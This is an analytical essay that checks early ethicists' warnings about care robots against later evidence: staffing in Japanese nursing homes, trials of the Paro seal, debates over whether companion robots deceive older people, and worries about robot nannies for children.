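Sparrow and Sparrow also argued that when a machine takes over washing residents or cleaning floors, residents lose the conversation that came with the work, even if nobody decided to end it. Carers usually talk to the people they wash, dress or feed, and many frail people have no other regular human contact. In institutions, cleaners often provide much of that contact. Older Australians who lived alone spent more than 79% of their waking hours by themselves. Sparrow and Sparrow cited research linking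 social contact with better care, less depression and longer life, and concluded that residents would suffer.

They therefore objected even to robot cleaners. A human cleaner can ask an old person where the armchair should go, which gives her a small decision to make and somebody who takes her wishes seriously.

Sparrow and Sparrow doubted that robots would soon be cheap enough to compete with badly paid carers. They accepted machines that help staff turn people in bed or carry meal trays, as long as care homes did not then cut staff or hours. They suspected that managers would make those cuts.

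Noel and Amanda Sharkey's 2012 paper *Granny and the Robots* also listed the loss of human contact first among its six concerns. In *Robots in aged care* (2015), Sparrow imagined a windowless nursing home where machines do everything, the residents seem happy and no outsider has visited for five years. He called the story science fiction and did not expect such a home to exist, but he thought economic incentives favoured moving in that direction. He expected homes to buy robots when a robot could do a task for less than a person, and thought it "naive" to expect them to spend the savings on more human contact.

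Sparrow extended the argument to charities and public providers, which compete with private companies and depend on welfare budgets that governments keep trying to cut. He also noted that robots could solve the shortage of carers, as their advocates said they would, only by doing carers' work. One co-author of an Australian industry paper had said openly that technology should reduce the number of people needed, "possibly by 5 per cent".

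As Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledged, many robot builders wanted machines to do the dull work so that carers would have more time to keep people company. The philosophers Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argued in 2010 that robot caregivers could expand people's freedom. Robert Sparrow granted that some people might prefer a machine to a stranger for bathing or dressing, because needing another person's help embarrasses them.

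Both sides assume that robots will save labour, but they disagree about what managers will do with the time saved. That decision depends at least as much on budgets, labour markets and law as on the robots.

### What happened to staffing in Japan

Japan's government began subsidising the development of care robots in 2013. From 2015 it also gave Japan's 47 prefectural governments money they could use to help nursing homes buy the robots. This subsidy typically covered half of a robot's price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

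Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and labor in the service sector*, used these subsidies to study 857 nursing homes that had answered a national survey by Japan's Care Work Foundation in 2017. The homes had these robots:

| Type of robot | Share of homes |
|---|---|
| Any robot | 26.0% |
| Monitoring (detects that someone has left the bed or fallen) | 14.9% |
| Transfer (helps staff to move people, for example from bed to wheelchair) | 7.7% |
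| Mobility (helps residents to move, bathe or use the toilet) | 5.3% |
| Communication (provides comfort and interaction) | 2.8% |

The ethicists worried mainly about robots that wash, feed or talk to people. The most common robot in these homes was more like an alarm, and some readers would hesitate to call it a robot.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because homes with robots were larger and more likely to have a personnel manager and to be trying to improve wages to keep staff. Tosaka, Funada and Goto found a similar pattern among a wider range of care providers. A well-run home may have both more robots and more staff without either causing the other. Homes may also buy robots because they cannot find carers, which would bias the comparison in the opposite direction.

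Eggleston and colleagues dealt with this by using an instrumental variable, something that changes whether a home gets a robot but has no other influence on its staffing. Their instrument was the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home, which ranged from zero to a little over one. No home chooses its prefecture's plan. If a generous plan affects staffing only by persuading homes to buy robots, any difference in staffing between generous and less generous prefectures must come from the robots. Since a plan persuades only some homes, the researchers have to scale the difference up:

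effect of having robots = difference in staffing ÷ difference in adoption

According to their estimates, an increase of half a planned robot per home raised the chance that a home had a robot by about 21.4 percentage points and the number of care workers by about 6%. Dividing 0.06 by 0.214 gives 0.28, so a home that got robots because of the subsidy employed about 28% more care workers. The same method gave 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall.

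All of the increase came from workers on part-time or temporary contracts with fewer benefits. The number of regular employees did not change measurably. Robots also seem to have made it easier to keep staff. About a third of homes reported a problem with retention, and having robots lowered the chance that a home reported one by 26 percentage points.

The direction of these results is easier to believe than their size. An extra 28% is a large effect for what may be a few bed sensors, and the simple comparison without the instrument gave only about 4% more care workers, which could be chance. The method also fails if prefectures that subsidised robots generously helped homes recruit in other ways. Eggleston and colleagues accounted for other subsidies for securing workers and found that labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without robot subsidies, but these checks can't rule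 out every other difference. In an earlier version of the study, *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) also found that robots reduced the monthly wages of regular nurses. They thought this was consistent with a lighter workload, though nurses may not have welcomed the lower pay. Even with these doubts, the study provides no evidence that these homes bought robots and dismissed their carers.

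Three of the same researchers then followed nursing homes with surveys in early 2020 and 2022. The numbers in their summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, are much smaller. The average home had 7.7 monitoring robots in 2020, and doubling that number was associated with about 3% more care staff, or 1.2 extra people. Homes that added robots also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. But homes with more mobility robots had more falls, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more than they safely could. These are correlations, so better management could explain some of the improvement.

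### Did carers spend the saved time with residents?

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024), the main paper from those surveys, reports that as robots did a larger share of certain tasks, care workers moved their effort towards "human touch" tasks. This is the best evidence for the hope that robots would free carers' time. But the finding is about how homes divide up the work, and a carer can do a "human touch" task quickly. Fewer bed sores suggest that residents received more attention, but they do not show that carers spent more time talking with them.

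A Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring contact. Among workers who had used monitoring robots, 42% said the robots reduced their psychological burden and 32% said they now made fewer visits to residents' rooms, so the robots did replace some in-person visits.

Whether residents lost anything depends on what the visits were like. A carer who checks at three in the morning that a resident is breathing may only wake him up. Sparrow and Sparrow allowed that monitoring might be good where visits are intrusive, but they feared it would also replace the regular call to see how somebody is. The survey figure does not separate these two kinds of visit. Researchers could settle this by recording how many minutes a day each resident spends with another person, before and after a home installs the sensors. Such a study would cost little compared with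 the subsidies.

### The care home that sent its robots back

The anthropologist James Wright reached a much gloomier view by watching robots in use. His book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023) describes fieldwork with robot engineers and then in a nursing home he calls Sakura. In an interview with Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, he says he spent seven months there, long enough to see how staff worked before the robots came and after they left. The home tried out the lifting robot Hug, the robot seal Paro and the humanoid Pepper.

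Wright expected Hug to be popular because more than 80% of the carers had back pain, but they rejected it, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots. They wanted to care for people with their own hands, and one said the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". According to Anne Allison's review of the book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*, some residents didn't mind the robots or liked them, especially Paro, and most of the objections came from staff. After six-week trials, the director decided none of the three had saved enough work to be worth keeping.

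The robots also created work for carers, who had to clean, store, update and move them. Wright calls this a kind of deskilling, because carers spent more of their time handling equipment and less on the skilled part of the job, talking to residents and getting to know them. Staff at Sakura often said they wanted to be close to residents, but Wright found that the robots increased the distance between them.

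Sparrow and Sparrow expected contact to fall because managers would employ fewer carers. At Sakura the carers stayed but the machines took up their attention, a danger Sparrow and Sparrow had not described. Pepper has caused the same difficulty elsewhere. A Gulf Today columnist found one slumped in the corner of a Japanese care facility (*AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not*, 2026). Staff restarted it to lead an exercise class, but a human handler stood beside it doing the same movements, so the robot saved no labour.

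The home eventually bought robot vacuum cleaners. Wright explains that the carers did not want to clean the floors. This small case goes against the Sparrows' example of a robot replacing a friendly cleaner, because the carers at Sakura had been doing the cleaning themselves and the robots saved them time.

Wright studied one home for only six weeks, and some of the extra work might have disappeared once the staff got used to the machines. Still, his findings are compatible with the national figures. Sakura tested a lifter, a seal and a humanoid, while the link between robots and extra staff was strongest for monitoring robots, which need far less attention. A survey of which homes have robots will also tend to miss those that tried some and returned them, so it may overstate how useful robots are.

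### Why Japan is a weak test of the warning

The nursing homes in the 2017 study are all non-profit, as the law requires, and the government sets their prices. They have no shareholders to profit from staff cuts. The results therefore bear on Sparrow's claim that even charities would replace people, but not on what he expected from companies.

Staffing rules also don't explain why a typical home kept its carers, because it could have cut some without breaking the rules. Japanese law requires at least one carer or nurse for every three residents, and the average home in the study's larger group, which gives long-term care, had one for every 1.2 residents. These figures count part-timers as whole people, which makes the margin look wider than it was.

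The shortage of workers is a bigger problem for the test. Care employers in Japan advertise about twice as many jobs per applicant as employers in general. In late 2025, 64.0% of homes in a survey by Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency (2026) said they were short of staff, by an average of 5.5 people. A short-staffed manager has no reason to dismiss a carer when a robot arrives. Sparrow and Sparrow worried about a temptation that arises when a manager could hire a person but would rather not pay for one.

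A shortage also changes what counts as a loss of contact. Suppose a home needs forty carers, can find only thirty-five, and buys a robot that lets them manage. If the home could not have hired five more, residents have lost nothing. But if it could have found them by paying more, residents have lost the company of five people, even though nobody was dismissed. Gulf Today's columnist is concerned with this second case, warning that governments and companies will use robots to avoid harder remedies such as higher wages. Comparing staff numbers before and after the purchase cannot distinguish the two cases, because the home has thirty-five carers throughout.

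The most important gap is the missing data on hours, because the warning was about hours of human contact and a count of employees is a poor substitute. Eggleston and colleagues knew how many people worked in each home but not for how long, and they say they cannot tell whether staffing per resident rose or fell. If two part-timers working 16 hours a week each replaced one carer working 40, the home would employ one more person but provide eight fewer hours of care a week. This could have happened on a large scale, since all the growth was in flexible contracts, many of them part-time, but the extra workers could also have added hours.

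Evidence from for-profit homes would be more informative, but robots remain uncommon in nursing homes outside Japan, and there seems to be no comparable study of a for-profit system. Sparrow wrote that Australia's private providers had a clear record of cutting services to the legal minimum. He supported this with two online accounts of poor care, both about staffing in general, not robots. His suspicion of these providers is reasonable but unproven.

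The legal minimum for staffing may be changing. According to a survey plan from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the government relaxed staffing requirements in 2024, as a special exception, for certain residential homes that make advanced use of technology. Allowing homes to have fewer staff because they use machines is close to what Sparrow and Sparrow feared. The ministry undertook to check the effects on residents' safety, the quality of care and the burden on staff. If it also recorded how much time staff spend with residents, Japan would become a much better test of whether care robots reduce human contact.

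### Japan's own targets

The Japanese government's 2007 forecast, *Innovation 25*, described life in 2025 with robots fully integrated into the home and everyday routine. Wright told Danely in 2023 that this vision had not been realized, and sales of companion and care robots since then do not contradict this.

Two goals of Japan's 2015 Robot Strategy, according to Eggleston and colleagues, were to raise the share of people who want to use robots when providing care from 60% to 80%, and to reduce carers' risk of back pain by using robots to move people. Neither goal concerns company for residents. Meeting the first goal also wouldn't show that the robots were useful, since someone can want to use a robot and then find it useless.

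The evidence on both goals is only indirect. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in January 2020, and over 85% agreed that transfer robots reduce the physical burden on staff. But managers don't do most of the lifting, and the carers at Sakura refused the machine even though they had sore backs. Fewer than 8% of nursing homes had transfer robots in 2017, so the robots can't have done much to protect carers' backs nationwide by then.

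Adoption has grown more slowly than the publicity suggested. The share of nursing homes with any robot rose from 17.6% in 2016 to 26% in 2017, and 43 of Japan's 47 prefectures offered subsidies by 2019. But Allison cites a 2019 study of more than 9,000 care facilities in which only about 10% had introduced a robot, and Wright thinks actual use was lower still. The 10% figure is probably lower than the nursing-home figures because the study covered a wider mix of providers, and home-visit services have less use for bed sensors than nursing homes do.

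Fukuoka Prefecture surveyed its care providers in autumn 2025. Of the 1,386 that replied, 18.6% had care robots, 8.9% had partly introduced them, and 58.2% still had none after a decade of subsidies. Only about one provider in six replied, and those with robots may have been more likely to reply.

The warning that care robots would reduce older people's contact with others should be judged separately for staffing and for human contact, because a home can employ more people and still give each resident less time. Any conclusion about staffing should also distinguish non-profit homes, which researchers have studied, from for-profit homes, where robots are still rare.

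| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Non-profit homes that adopt robots will use them to replace staff (Sparrow and Sparrow; Sparrow) | Wrong for the number of people employed in Japan up to 2022; undecided for hours worked |
| For-profit homes that adopt robots will use them to replace staff (Sparrow and Sparrow; Sparrow) | Untested |
| Residents of homes with robots will have less human contact (Sparrow and Sparrow; the Sharkeys) | Undecided for lack of data in Japan; untested in most other countries |
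| Robots will free carers to spend more time with people (many robot builders) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Robots fully integrated into daily life in Japan by 2025 (*Innovation 25*) | Wrong |
| 80% of people willing to use robots when providing care (Robot Strategy) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Less risk of back pain for carers through transfer robots (Robot Strategy) | Undecided for lack of data |

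## Did companion robots comfort older people or deceive them?

Companion robots have given some older people a little comfort, though much of the pleasure fades as the novelty wears off. In the largest trial of Paro, the robot seal, people with dementia enjoyed their time with it more than an ordinary afternoon in a care home. But it did not clearly improve their mood more than the same seal with its electronics switched off. Early critics warned that any comfort would depend on deceiving people about what the robot was. That may be true of some users, but hardly anyone has studied what users believe.

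### Useless, deceptive or wrong?

The critics made three claims, often within a few pages of each other. The first was that companion robots would not work. Sparrow and Sparrow wrote in 2006 that no existing robot could hold the interest of "a normal adult for more than a few hours", and they suspected that many Aibos were already forgotten in cupboards. Sharkey wrote in 2008 that Paro and similar robots were "still toys" that did not relieve old people's isolation, although they might ease relatives' guilt.

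Another claim was that robots could comfort people only by deceiving them. Sparrow and Sparrow claimed that anyone who feels loved by a machine must be deluded about it, and that deceiving people like this wrongs them even if it makes them happier. Sharkey wrote more cautiously that the success of these robots "may stem from" delusion.

Trials can test whether robots comfort people, and interviews can show what people believe about the robots, though not always when the person interviewed has severe dementia. Whether a comforting false belief wrongs the person who holds it is a moral judgement.

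Sparrow and Sparrow gave two reasons for thinking it does. People have a duty, though a minor one, to see the world as it is. More importantly, most people want to have friends, not just to believe they have them. They used the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its user a convincing illusion of a better life. Sparrow and Sparrow thought most people would refuse to swap their real lives for it, so people must care about more than how life feels. A lonely woman who thinks a robot loves her therefore lacks what she wanted, however happy she is, and anyone who set out to create that belief has manipulated her.

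Sparrow and Sparrow acknowledged an exception to their argument in a footnote, where they wrote that somebody could enjoy a robot as an amusing object, with no illusions about it. They compared this to having an interesting view from the window and doubted that it would improve anyone's life much or for long. Their objection therefore rests partly on the factual claim that large or lasting benefits require delusion.

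### A trial with the robot switched off

One way to test that claim is to remove whatever makes the robot seem alive and see how much of the benefit remains. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) did this in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia*, a study of 415 residents with dementia in 28 care homes in Queensland, Australia. They randomly assigned whole homes, rather than individual residents, to three groups so that residents in different groups would not mix. In nine homes, 138 residents received Paro. In ten homes, 140 residents received a Paro with its robotic features disabled, which made it in effect a soft toy. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, received their usual care.

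On three afternoons a week for ten weeks, an assistant gave each resident the seal and left them alone with it for 15 minutes. In all earlier studies, according to Moyle and colleagues, a person had helped keep residents interested, so nobody could separate the robot's effect from the helper's. The researchers filmed the residents at intervals and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked to it, or showed pleasure or agitation. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

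The study reports the size of each clear difference as Cohen's d, which compares the gap between two groups with the ordinary variation between people:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.61 means the average resident with Paro scored higher than about 73% of the other group. At d = 0.12, the figure is only 55%.

| Outcome over ten weeks | Paro compared with the switched-off seal | Paro compared with usual care |
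|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More with Paro (d = 0.61) | Does not apply |
| Talking to the seal | More with Paro (d = 0.29) | Does not apply |
| Pleasure | No clear difference | More with Paro (d = 0.20) |
| Agitation on film | No clear difference | Less with Paro (d = 0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The study found no clear difference between Paro and the switched-off seal, but the electronics may still have produced much of the pleasure. On the study's pleasure scale, Paro scored 1.12 points higher than usual care, and its advantage over the switched-off seal could plausibly have been anything from −0.15 to 1.74 points.

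The evidence that the switched-off seal helped is also weak. Its only clear advantage over usual care across the ten weeks was that residents spent less time with a neutral expression. But a gap of almost the same size had appeared in the first recordings, before anybody received a seal. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short, but the results are also compatible with neither seal having much effect.

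Novelty explains part of Paro's success. In the first week, signs of pleasure rose by 6.2 points when residents received Paro and by 0.7 points when they received the switched-off seal. By the tenth week, the rises were 2.7 and 1.5 points, too close to distinguish statistically. Five weeks after the sessions ended, Paro had left no measurable benefit. Residents' attention fell less than their pleasure did, by about a quarter between the first week and the tenth.

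Sparrow and Sparrow expected roughly this pattern of small gains that shrink with time from a robot that amuses people without deluding them. But Moyle and colleagues did not measure what the residents believed, so some may have taken Paro for a live animal. The comparison with a switched-off seal does not rule this out, because a person with dementia can mistake even a limp toy for something living.

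The trial is also limited evidence against the remark about "a few hours". The average resident in the Paro group had about six and a half hours with the robot, out of a possible seven and a half over thirty 15-minute sessions, and residents were still looking at it at the end. But Sparrow and Sparrow had "normal" adults in mind, not residents like these, who may forget one session before the next and find the seal new again.

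Other evidence suggests that interest tends to last for weeks. *Granny and the robots*, the Sharkeys' 2012 paper, cites a news report about ifbot, a talking robot for old people. The director of a Japanese care home said that residents had liked it for about a month, and that "stuffed animals are more popular". Elsewhere in their paper, Sparrow and Sparrow set the limit at "a few weeks", which was a better estimate, though still too low for the most devoted owners of the first Aibo.

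### Did robots make people less lonely?

Isolation is a lack of contact with other people, which an observer could measure by counting visits. Loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, and someone can feel it even in a crowded lounge. As Sharkey said, a robot seal that adds no human contact leaves a person as isolated as before. It might still make them feel less lonely.

Two small studies suggest that companion robots can comfort older people, according to *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, a 2023 review by Haltaufderheide and colleagues. One was a trial in New Zealand by Robinson and colleagues, which the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* describes. For 12 weeks, 17 people spent an hour with Paro two afternoons a week, while 17 others did crafts, watched films or played bingo. Loneliness and depression fell slightly in the Paro group, but quality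 of life did not clearly improve. About half of the participants had no cognitive impairment and presumably knew they were holding a machine.

Robots may also reduce isolation indirectly, by giving people something to talk about. *Granny and the robots* describes a study in which Wada and Shibata filmed care home residents with Paro. The residents talked to one another more, and with less backbiting than before. In another study, an 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he got an Aibo. These benefits do not require anybody to believe that the robot is alive. Neither study rules out the possibility that a jigsaw or a photograph album would work as well.

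The Sharkeys were early to point out this weakness in a study by Banks and colleagues. The study found that visits from an Aibo reduced loneliness in care homes as much as visits from a real dog, but its control group had no visits. The Sharkeys argued that a prisoner in solitary confinement might also benefit from a robot, but would benefit far more from friendly company. They wanted researchers to compare robot visits with visits from a person who sat and chatted for the same length of time.

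An early pilot by Moyle's team came close to comparing Paro with extra human company. Nine people with dementia spent time with Paro while nine others attended a reading group, and the Paro group showed more pleasure and a better quality of life. Eighteen people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a later trial of 415 people had no group that received extra human company.

A Spanish trial suggests the choice of robot may not matter much. According to the review *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots*, Valenti Soler and colleagues gave 101 nursing home residents with dementia three months of therapy sessions with Paro, with a small humanoid called NAO, or with no robot. Apathy fell more in both robot groups than in the control group. In a second phase, with 110 residents, the researchers compared Paro with a dog and ordinary sessions, and the review lists no advantage for Paro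 in reducing apathy.

The evidence is weaker still for the talking companions ElliQ and Hyodol. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging announced that its ElliQ programme had reduced loneliness by 95%. That figure came from the agency's own users, with no comparison group of similar people who had no robot. People often join such a programme when they feel especially lonely, and many would feel somewhat better a few months later without a robot. Surveys of Hyodol's users have the same problem, and some of the benefit may come from the visit by the official who delivers the doll. A fair trial could give half the applicants the robot at once and the other half regular phone calls until their turn came.

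### What do users think the robot is?

Sparrow and Sparrow thought owners could be deluded about a robot without consciously mistaking it for an animal. They might unconsciously feel that the robot is pleased to see them. This makes the claim harder to refute, because if a man strokes Paro and says he knows it is a machine, a critic can reply that he is still unconsciously deluded.

The Sharkeys took a milder view in *Granny and the robots*. They suggested that an old person might play along with a robot as a theatre audience does, and that many people might see these machines as neither living things nor mere objects. Sherry Turkle and colleagues found that some old people wanted to know how the robots worked, while others were happy to accept them as they were. The Sharkeys concluded that psychologists needed to study further what old people believe about robots and how those beliefs affect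 them.

One later finding gives some reason to doubt that comfort depends on delusion. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a scoping review, describes a study of whether the severity of people's dementia predicted their response to ten weeks of sessions with Paro. People with milder impairment gained more. If delusion produced the benefit, one might expect them to gain less, because they should be the hardest to fool. But people with severe dementia may respond less to almost anything, so the finding is only suggestive.

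Some people certainly do form false beliefs about objects like these. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) cites research on doll therapy, in which carers give baby dolls to people with dementia. Many of them come to believe the doll is a real baby, and some try to feed it or give up their own bed so it can sleep. Since a plain doll can have this effect, a robot that moves and cries surely could too, though no one seems to have measured how often it does.

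There is equally little evidence about infantilisation, meaning treating adults like children. Critics of doll therapy had complained that it treats dementia as a second childhood, and *Granny and the robots* extends the worry to robot toys. But the Sharkeys doubted that the effect was inevitable. Turkle's group had found that old people felt they had "permission" to play with a robot because it seemed a valued, grown-up thing to do. That may be true of a gadget like Aibo but not of a talking doll like Hyodol. Researchers could ask users, or the relatives who see them with the robot, whether it feels infantilising. Their answers would not show whether giving someone a doll is disrespectful, because people can be disrespected without noticing.

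### Does deception have to be intended, or harmful?

Philosophers have disputed the charge of deception in several ways. Sharkey and Sharkey report that Tom Sorell and Heather Draper define deception as creating a false belief on purpose. Paro's makers did not intend anyone to think the robot was a real seal, and it can comfort people who know it isn't, so by this definition the makers deceived nobody.

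Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception does not require intention. Birds avoid the harmless viceroy butterfly because its markings resemble those of an inedible species, though the butterfly doesn't intend to mislead them. If somebody believes that a robot loves her, she is deceived, whatever its designers intended. This seems to describe her situation correctly, but it does little to show who is to blame. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen.

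In *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, Coeckelbergh (2017) compares the illusions of speaking machines with stage magic, where the audience helps to create the illusion and usually knows there is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for people who understand robots, but think it is less likely to apply to small children or old people with cognitive limitations. Coeckelbergh has also questioned the objection's assumptions that deception in care is always wrong and that future generations of old people will know as little about computers as today's. People who have used computers since childhood may be harder to fool at 80, but dementia could remove that advantage.

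Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* distinguishes three kinds of robotic deception. A robot may mislead people about the outside world, appear to have an inner state it lacks, or hide a capacity it has. Most of the argument about Paro concerns the second kind, because Paro appears to have feelings it does not have. A companion robot that secretly recorded its owner's conversations would be an example of the third, and it would wrong her even if she never mistook it for a friend.

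The Sharkeys' position changed. In 2008 Noel Sharkey warned of systematic delusion. By 2020, Sharkey and Sharkey held that deception by robots is wrong when it harms individuals or society, and they accepted evidence that Paro can help vulnerable people. The harms they feared include old people neglecting their human relationships, worrying about the robot or telling it secrets that it passes on, and relatives visiting less because the robot provides company. Researchers could measure all of these harms. The Sharkeys wanted makers of robots for vulnerable people to prove the benefits before selling them, much as drug companies must.

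This change makes the objection easier to test but weaker. Sparrow and Sparrow can still argue that a happy, unharmed person has been wronged, but how convincing that is may depend on the person. Nozick's thought experiment works because a healthy adult can compare a real life with an illusory one and prefer the real one. Someone with severe dementia who is frightened every afternoon may not be able to make that comparison, and an hour of calm may be worth more to her than knowing that the seal is a robot. The argument seems much stronger for a lonely but alert 75-year-old who has other options.

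Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications found through searches in early 2023. They list whether deception is acceptable for the sake of health benefits among the unsettled questions. They also warn of "empirical and conceptual weaknesses" and write that much of the debate consists of speculative hopes and fears. For instance, many authors argue that social robots will give carers more time to keep people company, although these robots are themselves meant to provide company. Others object that robots cannot give "good care" but do not specify whether good care means completing a task or having a relationship.

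Leineweber and colleagues did not rate the quality of the works they reviewed, so readers can't tell which of the many concerns they list are likely. They also repeat the assumption that Paro may improve the well-being of people with dementia only if carers accept some deception. The loneliness results from New Zealand and the better response of people with milder dementia give some reason to doubt this.

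Sparrow and Sparrow had proposed making the debate less speculative by holding a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question roboticists and their critics at length and then vote. They said the organisers should not ask people to choose between a robot and no carer at all, because societies can also pay for more human care. They thought participants would be highly unlikely to approve most of the roles that roboticists had suggested for robots. Nobody appears to have held such a poll on the scale they described.

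| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| No robot of 2006 could interest a normal adult for more than a few hours (Sparrow and Sparrow) | Wrong, though interest could fade within weeks |
| Paro and similar robots do not relieve old people's isolation (Sharkey) | Undecided for lack of data; two small studies found less loneliness |
| Companion robots comfort people only by deluding them (Sparrow and Sparrow) | Undecided for lack of data |
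| People who enjoy a robot without delusion gain little, and not for long (Sparrow and Sparrow) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Robot toys may infantilise old people (the Sharkeys) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Well-informed older people would reject robots in most care roles (Sparrow and Sparrow) | Untested |
| Deceiving people with robots wrongs them even if they feel better (Sparrow and Sparrow) | None, because it is a moral judgement |

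## Were children left in the care of robots?

Some ethicists feared in 2008 and 2010 that parents would hand their children over to robots, but parents do not seem to have done so. The child-minding machines of that time never became capable of keeping a child safe on their own. Talking toys that run on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached young children in 2025 and 2026. But most of the faults that testers found concern what the toys say, which the early warnings hardly covered.

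### How a safe robot could harm a child

In 2008, Sharkey saw little harm in a robot that entertained a child for a short time, as television does. He worried that once robots could keep children physically safe, parents might leave their children "without human contact for many hours a day or perhaps for several days". On this argument, safer robots make long absences more likely, because they remove the parents' main reason for coming back.

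Sharkey and Sharkey developed the warning in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), mainly for children up to five. Psychologists find that attachment, the deep bond between an infant and a main carer, develops best when the carer notices what the child needs and responds suitably. A robot might detect that a child was crying but not whether the child had lost a toy or suffered abuse. Sharkey and Sharkey concluded that a child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

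They looked 5 to 15 years ahead, to between 2015 and 2025, but would not vouch for the dates. They also thought robots might hold "superficially convincing" conversations with young children within 5 to 10 years.

Sharkey and Sharkey's evidence about parents was weak. They quoted online reviews of the Hello Kitty Robot, a machine that could recognise faces and chat but could not move. One reviewer wrote that it kept her 18-month-old busy "for hours on end", and another that her son called it "Kitty Mommy". Sharkey and Sharkey admitted they could not authenticate the reviews, some of which read like jokes.

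There was better evidence that children would like the robots. Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan had placed QRIO, a small humanoid made by Sony, in a day-care centre for five months. The toddlers touched it more than they touched a teddy bear or a motionless toy robot, and came to treat it more like another child. They lost interest when the researchers made it perform a fixed dance routine. NEC was also testing PaPeRo, which sent pictures of the child to a parent's phone and told jokes or danced when it could not follow a conversation. Sharkey reported that most children in these trials preferred the robot to a teddy bear.

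Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledged that liking a robot is not the same as being attached to it in the psychologists' sense. The children also spent limited time with the robots each day, mostly with adults nearby.

### From Harlow's monkeys to two hours a day

Leaving infants with robots for months as an experiment would be unethical, so the Sharkeys turned to research on monkeys. In the 1950s, the psychologist Harry Harlow raised baby macaques in isolation with artificial mothers, some made of bare wire and some covered in soft cloth. The babies clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one fed them, and they explored a strange room more bravely when the cloth one was there. But they did not develop normally, and they rocked, clutched themselves and behaved oddly towards other monkeys. Similarly, children who grew up with very little human care in Romanian orphanages had much lower intellectual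 performance than children raised in families.

This evidence suggests that an infant can become attached to an object and still suffer badly from having nothing else. It is much weaker evidence about a child who spends part of the day with a robot and the rest with her parents. To judge her case, we would need to know how harm increases with time spent in the robot's care.

Harlow's results don't show whether two hours a day with a robot would harm a toddler who is awake for 12. If harm rises in proportion to the hours spent with a robot, two hours would do one-sixth as much harm as total robot care, which could still be serious. But if she needs only six hours of good human care a day and gains nothing from more, two hours with a robot would do no harm.

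Even a child raised entirely by robots might suffer less harm than the monkey experiments suggest. Baby monkeys developed more normally when their cloth mother swung from the ceiling, and those raised with dogs did better still. A robot that responds to a child might also do less damage than a motionless figure.

Sharkey and Sharkey explained in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010) that they had deliberately chosen the extreme case. Engineers often test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. This works because they can go on to test lighter loads, but nobody had equivalent data for children and robots.

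Research on ordinary day care is a closer comparison, and the Sharkeys cited some of it. In one study, teachers reported more problems in children who had spent more time in childcare centres. Another found higher levels of a stress hormone in children whose group carers gave them less focused attention. These effects are far milder than those in the orphanages, but the carers were human. The Sharkeys concluded that a couple of hours a day with a robot was unlikely to do more harm than television, "if we are careful about what we permit the robot to do".

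What the robot replaces also matters. A child loses much more human contact if two hours with a robot replace time with her father than if they replace time watching cartoons.

### The replies

The journal Interaction Studies published the 2010 paper with a set of commentaries. Almost all the commentators agreed that leaving a child entirely in the care of robots would be a bad idea, but they disagreed about whether this would happen and how shorter periods of robot care would affect children.

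Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse replied in "Time will tell – why it is too early to worry" (Interaction Studies, *Volume 11, Issue 2*, 2010). They expected robots to become much better company than Harlow's wire figures. Sharkey and Sharkey answered that this was part of the problem, because the longer a robot holds a child's interest, the longer it can keep her away from people.

Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, argued that a child with a part-time robot carer would probably still bond mainly with humans, and that the quality of human care would decide how the child developed. This is a good objection to worries about part-time use, but it does not address the extreme case. Bryson, in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won’t Do Much Psychological Damage*, agreed with the Sharkeys on many points but warned that exaggerating a threat is no more helpful than trivialising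 it. Two other commentators, Zoll and Spielhagen, thought the Sharkeys were too relaxed. They feared that even short sessions might affect attachment, because a robot invites a relationship in a way that television does not.

Movellan, who had helped run the QRIO trial, denied that robots would fool children for long. He wrote that any child older than nine months could work out a robot's limits within minutes. The Sharkeys replied by quoting his own paper, which reported bonding between toddlers and the robot.

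*The Ethics of Robotic Caregivers* (2017), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, argued that many of the concerns disappear if robots work as partners to human carers instead of replacing them. That is probably true, but the Sharkeys feared that a helper would gradually become a substitute. One commentator, Blay Whitby, had described how parents might begin with strict limits and then relax them because of long working hours.

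Bryson suggested that manufacturers would avoid advertising their robots as nannies because they could face lawsuits. Instead, they would sell an appealing machine for entertainment, perhaps with a disclaimer on the box, and leave parents to discover that it could keep a child occupied. Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that robots were more likely to arrive this way than through false advertising.

Few commentators questioned whether a robot could keep a small child safe without an adult watching. The Sharkeys were disappointed, because their argument depended on robots being able to do this. They were "pretty sure" that it was possible.

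### The nannies that never arrived

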